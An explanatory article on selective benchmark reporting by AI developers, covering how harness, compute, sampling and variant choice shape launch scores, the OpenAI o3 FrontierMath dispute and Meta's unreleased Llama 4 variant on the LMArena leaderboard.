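# Selective benchmark reporting in frontier AI launches, from FrontierMath to Llama 4

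## How a launch score is produced and what makes it checkable

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. The companies that build the most capable ones, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announce each new model with a set of test scores. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Customers choose products partly by these scores, and researchers and governments treat them as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. The company that sells the model usually also runs the test, sets its conditions and decides which results to publish. Selective reporting means publishing results for the models, tests, settings or rivals that make a product look better and leaving out others.

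Two launches led to public disputes over selective benchmark reporting. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Meta used an unreleased version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. Both disputes were about the steps between a model and its published score, not all of which appear in a table of scores.

### The choices behind a score

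The company has to choose which model to test. One product name can cover several variants with different training or tuning, and even models that share one trained network can score differently if their safeguards differ. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, but when Fable 5's filters flag a request as risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. According to LLM Stats, a website that tracks model scores, the launch table gave the Mythos 5 figure on tests of this kind, although most customers could use only Fable 5.

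Developers are just as free to choose the benchmark. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) point out in *GardenBench* that developers pick which results go into their own documents and sometimes write the test as well, as Anthropic did with the biology benchmark BioMysteryBench. A company may also run only part of a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI scored o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

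The score also depends on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model in a test, including its prompts, tools, time limits and retries. For a multiple-choice question, the harness is little more than a prompt, but it matters a great deal on agentic benchmarks, where the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

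The hardware a benchmark runs on also affects the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the least and the most resources. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model install large packages and try resource-intensive methods, which allowed it to solve tasks it otherwise couldn't.

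Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, for example for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test, Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the maximum, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting. The effort setting therefore affects both Fable 5's score and its lead over GPT-5.5, which grew from about six points at low effort to about 25 at the maximum.

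Finally, the company chooses which rivals to include in its table and finds scores for them. It can run new tests of its own model, using the best configuration it has found, and copy the competitors' scores from leaderboards or earlier announcements. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) accepts quoting a published result if the source is clear and the test conditions are the same. Marie objects to treating the company's model differently from its rivals, because the table then looks like a single experiment that nobody carried out.

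### One model, several true scores

The number of attempts and the rule for combining them can multiply a score without any change to the model. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of a benchmark's 100 questions. On 50 of the questions, it is right in 40% of attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than a few percent. On the other 50, it is right in only 5% of attempts, and the same wrong answer appears in 30%.

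| Way of counting | 50 easier questions | 50 harder questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Most common of 64 answers | almost 100% | almost 0% | about 50% |
| Any of 64 answers right | almost 100% | about 96% | about 98% |

On an easier question, the correct answer appears about 26 times in 64 attempts and the most common wrong answer perhaps three times, so a vote among the attempts almost always picks the correct answer. The correct answer can win without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which it wins with 20% of the votes because the wrong answers all differ from one another. On a harder question, the correct answer appears about three times and the most common wrong answer about 19 times, so the vote almost always fails. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when one wrong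 answer is likelier than the correct one, the chance that the vote picks the correct answer shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

All three scores are true, but they measure different things. A user may never get the 98% performance, because somebody has to recognise the one correct answer among 64. That is feasible for code with a good set of tests, or for a proof that software can check, but not for most questions.

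Real models show the same spread. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored about 27% on single attempts, 45% by vote and 88% if any correct attempt counted. The gap between the last two scores can be much smaller. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the vote among 16 responses reached 78.4% across three models, against 87.7% if any correct response counted. A table that sets one company's vote score beside another's single-attempt score compares two different quantities.

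### The standard error

Chance affects a score even when every setting is fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

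√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 71% to 83%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's runs of one open model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings, where the averages ranged from 74% to 80% and the differences were not statistically significant.

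The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each score has a standard error of three points, the difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and a lead must exceed roughly eight points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because both tend to do poorly on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the threshold in this example falls to about six points. This calculation requires the result on each question, which a table of totals does not include. In one public comparison of several models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

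Rerunning the model on the same questions reduces the uncertainty only a little. In the logs that Bay and Yearick studied, 10,000 attempts at each problem carried about as much information on overall accuracy as two independent attempts, so adding questions helps more than adding attempts. The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty because it assumes that the questions are unrelated. When Miller corrected for this on a test that repeats each question in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The formula also does not account for differences in set-up. For agentic coding tests, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below three points until the configurations are known to match.

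### The launch post and the system card

Most readers see the score in a launch post, the company's public announcement of a model. Anthropic's post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a table comparing the models' scores with those of rival models, feedback from early customers, prices, and a description of the safeguards. It refers readers to the system card for the full tests.

A system card (some companies say "model card") is a longer document that the company publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from Anthropic, covers the training process, the decision to release, tests for sabotage and honesty, and the model's welfare. If a company gives its benchmark settings, they are usually in the system card, though they may be hard to find. According to Digital Applied, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains on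 page 253 that scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort unless noted, and that rivals' figures come from the rivals' own cards.

The longer document can contain mistakes too. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for these two models two days after publishing it. Figures in three sections had used the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the text had given the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on a test called Vending-Bench. To its credit, Anthropic recorded both corrections in the changelog, but somebody repeating the test would rely on these details.

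California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, but the required contents do not include the settings behind ordinary benchmark scores. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played. Developers may include it in a system card.

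### Four conditions for an outside check

To check a launch score, an outsider needs access to the same model, questions and settings, and has to know who had seen the questions beforehand.

Outside testers cannot always get access to the same model. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so nobody outside could test it independently, and testers of Fable 5 had to decide how to score questions that its filters blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A model may also change after its launch. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about a hundred small tests every day in the second half of August 2026 and saw the top three models frequently change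 rank, though random variation could account for some of that.

Anyone can repeat a test whose questions are public, but those questions may end up in the next model's training data. If the questions are private, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. One response is a held-out set, meaning test problems or their solutions that a third party keeps from the company whose model it tests. This only works while the company doesn't have the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required that all prompts, which would have included the private questions, be retained for 30 days.

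*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting format, examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained an average of 0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties' entries. Some of these gaps may be due to how the data were collected, since they came largely from automatic converters and leaderboards, which can miss a setting that a company gave in a footnote. Such omissions have less effect on a second finding, that only one party had reported any score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

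Rerunning a benchmark cannot reveal prior exposure. An outsider could reproduce a score exactly and still not know whether the model had seen the questions in training or whether its developers had the solutions. Only disclosure by the company or the benchmark's owner can settle that.

### What selective reporting is not

A score that outsiders cannot check may still be accurate. Critics of launch claims sometimes treat several faults as one, though these faults need different evidence.

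Fabrication means publishing a number that no test run produced. There is little sign that it is common. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs, and found that most agreed closely and that systematic over-estimation was rare. GPQA scores are easy to reproduce because the questions are public and the test needs hardly any harness, so the result is weaker evidence about agentic tests. Selective reporting does not require false numbers. If a company runs ten benchmarks and publishes accurate scores for only the six it wins, a perfect rerun of those six would confirm every score.

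Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It can happen by accident, since companies train on vast amounts of text from the web. The model did give the answers that were scored, but the score may reflect memory rather than the skill readers assume it measures.

Using a test to guide development can inflate the score even if no question enters the training data. Developers run the benchmark on each candidate version, keep the one that scores best, adjust the prompts or the harness, and run it again. Epoch AI warns of this risk when evaluators tailor the harness to each model. Part of the gain is luck. Suppose a company tries 20 equally capable versions on a test with a standard error of three points. If their errors were independent, the best score would be five or six points above the versions' true level on average. Because the versions all face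 the same questions, their errors are partly shared and the real effect is smaller, but it still biases the published score upwards. Searching the training data for leaked questions would not detect this inflation, but testing the model on new questions that the developers had never used to choose between versions would.

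## OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath and the undisclosed funding

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians. A program can check each answer, which is usually a large number or a complicated expression, and reviewers tried to keep the chance of guessing it below 1%. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November. They tested six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Because the problems were new and unpublished, a model could not have picked up the answers from the web. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying paper mentioned that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and paid for them.

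### What the two organisations disclosed, and when

OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the company's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best model scoring 2.0%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from that line that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

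The dispute began in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. By then Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologised, writing that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data (quoted in Search Engine Journal).

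A few days later, Epoch AI gave a fuller account with a different emphasis in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which was online by 24 January. It explained that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and that it had asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. But the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and access. On that reading, OpenAI got Epoch AI to agree to stay silent in public, but Epoch AI alone was responsible for not telling contributors that an AI company was involved.

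Besiroglu acknowledged telling some contributors that an AI laboratory was providing funding, without naming it. Others knew nothing about the funding. Contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and The Decoder reports that most expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

The clarification also stated that OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all of them except a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so rival developers could not study them.

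Epoch AI's descriptions of the held-out set changed within days. In his apology, Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed and allowed independent checks. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, the organisation's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing it and had not verified the 25% score. In the clarification, Epoch AI confirmed Glazer's account, saying that it was finalising a set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. So in January 2025, nobody could have used a held-out set to check the December score.

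Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement did not rule out using the scores to choose between candidate versions of a model. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a public denial on Twitter, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but the dates give it some support. OpenAI's score came from a version of the problem set dated 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement, though the company may have had earlier versions.

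### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath.

Chance alone does not explain the gap. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error is 3.2 points for a score of 25.2% on the 180 problems OpenAI used, and 1.8 points for a score of 10% on the 290 problems Epoch AI used. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The gap is roughly 15 points, about four times that standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand comparisons.

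OpenAI had already published the lower number, however. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a republished news report, points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Before o3's release, Glazer had similarly observed that the announcements of o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini each contained one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. In the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the higher score and attributed it to "aggressive test-time compute settings", a condition that most retellings omitted.

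The two test scores may differ for at least four reasons. The model had changed between the tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and general usefulness. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three other possible causes: a more powerful harness, more test-time compute and a different set of problems.

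The change in the problem set probably accounts for only part of the gap. The December model scored 25.2%, or about 45 of 180 problems, and Epoch AI's later set of 290 probably contains nearly all of those 180. If the released model had solved the same 45 and none of the added problems, it would still have scored about 15.5%.

It is harder to say how much the extra computing contributed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives some indication from a later model, GPT-5. Its score on a single attempt rose from 25% to 29% when it could use ten times as much text for its reasoning, and over 32 separate runs it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Glazer did not know which combination of computing, tools, harness and voting had produced OpenAI's higher scores, but was fairly sure that the public had no way to get those scores.

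The case of o3-mini is easier to interpret because there was no four-month wait between announcement and release. In its launch post of 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. The company called the figure provisional, and its chart showed lower results without tools. Epoch AI measured 11%. The 21-point gap cannot be due to tool access, since Epoch's harness also let models run Python, or to counting the best of several tries, since OpenAI's figure was for first attempts. The main remaining explanations are differences in the harness, the computing per attempt and the problem set, unless OpenAI had also tested a different internal version.

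Glazer had seen the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, which was extremely long. In it, o3-mini often caught its own errors and backtracked until it was confident in its approach. This is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test and that the extra computing helped. It also means that a customer who read "32%" and opened o3-mini got a weaker system than the one tested.

A second benchmark shows the same pattern for o3. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the December preview at OpenAI's invitation, and it tested the released model in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles:

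| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | low compute | 76% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | high compute | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium effort | 53% |

The preview's compute settings do not correspond to the released model's effort settings, even at the low end. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier ones, and ARC Prize refused to rank the result. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview it had demonstrated under the same name, and that it did not offer the preview's level of compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly. Because an outside body tested the preview on this benchmark,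 OpenAI inflating its own figures cannot explain the drop.

Even a correct FrontierMath score was hard to interpret. Glazer had been shocked by the 25% and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the early 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former olympiad medallist knew of no recent olympiad problem that o3-mini could solve, although it had scored 32% on FrontierMath. The medallist suggested that this was because FrontierMath requires a final answer, which rewards knowledge and accurate calculation, whereas the olympiad requires a proof. However, the medallist had used the ordinary chat interface, and later conceded that longer reasoning might matter more than they had assumed.

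### Glazer and Romer on whether to believe the score

In January 2025, Glazer thought o3's 25% score was legitimate. He believed that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset and had no incentive to lie about its internal tests, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it finished its own evaluation. The unstated reasoning about incentives is that false results are eventually exposed, and the damage to a company's reputation outweighs any gain.

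The economist Paul Romer replied in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this holds in science, where exposure ends a career, but not in a market that one firm may come to dominate. In such a market, he argued, a lie only has to last until the firm has an unbeatable lead, because customers who would like to punish the firm then have nowhere else to go. Romer predicted that OpenAI would not let Glazer assess o3 independently. He also dismissed the planned held-out set as an illusion, because a company that has the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

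Romer's account of incentives is a reason to want outside checks, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied, since it would apply to any score that an ambitious firm reports about itself. Its premise of a single winner also looks doubtful in hindsight. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an evaluation that Google commissioned in 2025, a Google model set the FrontierMath record at 29%. But the incentive depended on what OpenAI expected in December 2024, and it may well have expected to stay ahead.

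The prediction about testing failed for the released o3, which Epoch AI tested within days, finding a score far below the headline figure. It has held up for the December version, at least on FrontierMath. On whether OpenAI invented its numbers, Glazer's judgement has held up better than Romer's, given the reasoning Glazer later saw from o3-mini and the low score in the December chart. Epoch AI still needed the held-out problems to test whether access to the other problems had helped.

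### What the held-out problems can show

If a model has learned the solutions that OpenAI holds, it should score higher on those problems than on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had.

By 2026 the dataset consisted of Tiers 1–3, the original 300 problems (290 of them private), and Tier 4, a harder set of 50 (48 of them private). According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237, which left 53 held out. In Tier 4 it had the statements and solutions of 28 private problems and neither for the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro.

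| Model and tier | Solutions known to OpenAI | Held out | OpenAI's access to held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% | Statements only |

Romer's objection to the held-out set applies only to Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI could have commissioned its own solutions. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received, than on the other 28. Memorised solutions would produce the opposite result, and Epoch AI concluded after the GPT-5.2 Pro run that there was no evidence of over-fitting. However, the held-out set is small, so each problem is worth five percentage points. Its problems may also be easier than the other 28, which could hide a modest benefit from access.

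The Tiers 1–3 result points the other way, with a lead of ten points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, though, the comparison could easily miss a real effect. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/237 + 0.25/53),

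or 7.6 points, so a gap has to reach about 15 points before it counts as significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage, the advantage would have to be about 21 points. The observed ten points are compatible with no benefit at all and also with a benefit of more than 20.

These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's recent scores come mainly from memorised solutions, but they cover models from 2026, not the December 2024 version of o3.

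### The errors in the benchmark

The FrontierMath problems were less reliable than was realised in 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that about one in 20 contained an error, and in October 2025 Epoch AI used 10% as a cautious figure. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

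A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, so the errors mostly pushed scores down. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected problems, but rankings barely changed. Old scores therefore cannot be compared with new ones, though comparisons between models on the same old version are more reliable. The errors do little to explain the o3 gap, because both tests used uncorrected problems. The errors could help detect memorised answers, since a model that repeats a wrong official answer has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or learned the answer key.

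Later models have scored far above 25%. Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, and Digital Applied reports 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4. These scores do not show whether the 2024 disclosure was adequate. The December version of o3 has no score on the corrected problems, and calculating one would require either that version or its recorded answers to each question.

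## The Llama 4 variant on the arena leaderboard

Like OpenAI with o3, Meta announced a score for one version of a model and released another. Meta did both on the same day in April 2025, with Llama 4 Maverick. The score came from Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the answers they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes and has no answer key. Researchers at UC Berkeley ran it under its earlier names, Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

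### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings used in chess. The method gives each model a single rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate, leaving ties aside, is

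1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

Meta's variant was rated 1417. By the rating formula, it should win 64% of votes against a version rated 100 points lower and 70% against one rated 150 points lower.

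### The launch and the arena's response

Meta's launch post of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), introduced Scout and the larger Maverick, two models whose weights anyone could download. In it, Meta claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost for Maverick, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta had not released that experimental version, so the post attached the rating of a model customers could not get to a claim about the released model's value for money.

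Careful readers could have noticed Meta's label, which heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports described the tested version as optimised for conversation. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the variant ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed that it was the public release. They soon noticed that the model they had downloaded lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article written soon after the launch, called the results "fake" and the failure to release the tested model a slight to Meta's community. The rating came from real votes, so "fake" is too strong, but the complaint about the unreleased model was fair.

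On 8 April the arena released more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customised for human preference. It also promised to add the downloadable version and update its policies. The Decoder (2025) describes the variant's answers in those battles as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With "style control", the arena's adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the variant fell from second place to fifth. Style therefore explains some of its success, but it still ranked well above most models.

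The released Maverick entered the leaderboard within days, in about 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fall of 30 places may be less serious than it looks, since neighbouring models often differed by very little, according to The Decoder. The released model also did better on an index of seven tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, where it scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

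### Meta's replies and LeCun's statement

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality that users reported to hosting services that had not finished setting up the models, which he expected to take several days. Early test results did depend on such details. When Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43, though Maverick's rose by only one point. But hosting problems cannot explain why the arena variant and the downloadable model wrote so differently, because Meta had tuned them differently.

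Al-Dahle also denied a more serious charge, that Meta had trained the models on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". The arena episode is little help in judging this denial, because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing any test questions in advance.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His claim, which The Decoder reports in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, extends beyond the arena leaderboard. If the team picked a variant for each test, no single model achieved all the scores Meta published.

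LeCun did not lead the team and, by his own account, had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to found a company based on a rival approach. But he was still senior enough to hear what had happened, and he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. His statement is a reason to recheck the other scores, though in the remarks The Decoder reports he did not say which were affected. Outsiders can run the released Maverick on any public benchmark, which they could not do with the arena variant.

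### Private testing before the launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, published at the end of April 2025) examined how companies used the arena before they announced a model. The study combined records of two million battles with leaderboard histories covering 243 models from 42 providers. The arena's public data omitted battles with unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. The arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not affect the rankings.

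Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. These attributions relied on the models' descriptions of themselves, which are imperfect evidence. Seven of Meta's 27 had codenames beginning "unicorn-engine", and each of those had identified itself only one to four times. Without these seven, Meta would still have had 20 variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google, which had the next most. The study also coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, and a company with no launch due that spring would have had less to test. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so the study doesn't show how Meta chose the variant that reached 1417.

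Private testing also gives a company data, because arena users' prompts pass through its servers. Many of these prompts recur. In a sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the prompts appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of arena data in the training mix. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. The researchers also used MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, to check whether any improvement carried over.

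| Arena data in training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Training on the arena data made the model better at writing answers that GPT-4o preferred on this kind of prompt, with no sign of a broader gain in knowledge.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

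The study's main statistical argument is that when a company tests several variants and publishes only the best score, part of the gain is luck, as it is when a developer picks between candidate versions on a fixed benchmark. If the company enters ten identical copies of a model, each has an even chance of scoring above the model's true rating. The chance that all ten score below it is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, so the highest score is almost certainly an overestimate.

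The same reasoning works at any other threshold. If one copy scores below x with probability F(x), then all ten do so with probability F(x)^10, which is smaller whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best of ten scores is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any such threshold, and its average is higher. The average of all ten scores would be unbiased, so the bias comes from keeping only the highest.

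The gain from picking the highest-rated of several variants depends on how many votes each receives. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so noise alone would raise the top rating among ten equally good variants by about ten points (1.54 × 6.3).

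That is far less than the study's most quoted figure. In a summary box, Singh and colleagues state that testing ten variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points. In their main text and appendix, they give about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures are inconsistent. If the gain were 100 points, at least 90 would have to come from real differences, because noise between identical copies could account for only ten.

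Real differences between the variants would account for nearly all of the lead. If the best of ten variants leads by 100 points on average, the measured ratings must have a standard deviation of about 65 points (100/1.54). Noise of 6.3 points contributes only about 1% of that variance, so the chosen variant would on average be about 99 points better than a typical one. For a 50-point lead among 20 variants, the same calculation gives a true advantage of about 47 points.

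The researchers also tried the strategy on the real arena. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that the two were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### The arena's rebuttal

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. LMArena objected that the study's simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, noise added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical copies, the normal distribution gives about 14 points and the study's own approximation about 18, so the two sides roughly agree on the effect of noise. They mainly disagree about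 how much variants differ, which the private scores could settle.

LMArena also said that the bias soon disappears as new users vote. If the early votes still count, however, new votes dilute the bias only gradually. It halves when there are as many new votes as early ones, and falls to a tenth when there are nine times as many.

The arena was right that the confidence intervals of the identical Aya copies overlapped. With intervals of about 21 points on either side, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. This is consistent with the researchers' point that a company can gain several places by luck. The 38-point gap between the two 32B versions is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference.

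LMArena also defended pre-release testing itself, arguing that any substantial gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is persuasive when the company releases the variant that won, because its customers then get the model that voters preferred, although a rival that entered only one variant has had less help in choosing. The defence does not apply to Maverick, because Meta released a different model from the one it had entered. LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but its leaderboard had shown an unreleased variant in second place that same month.

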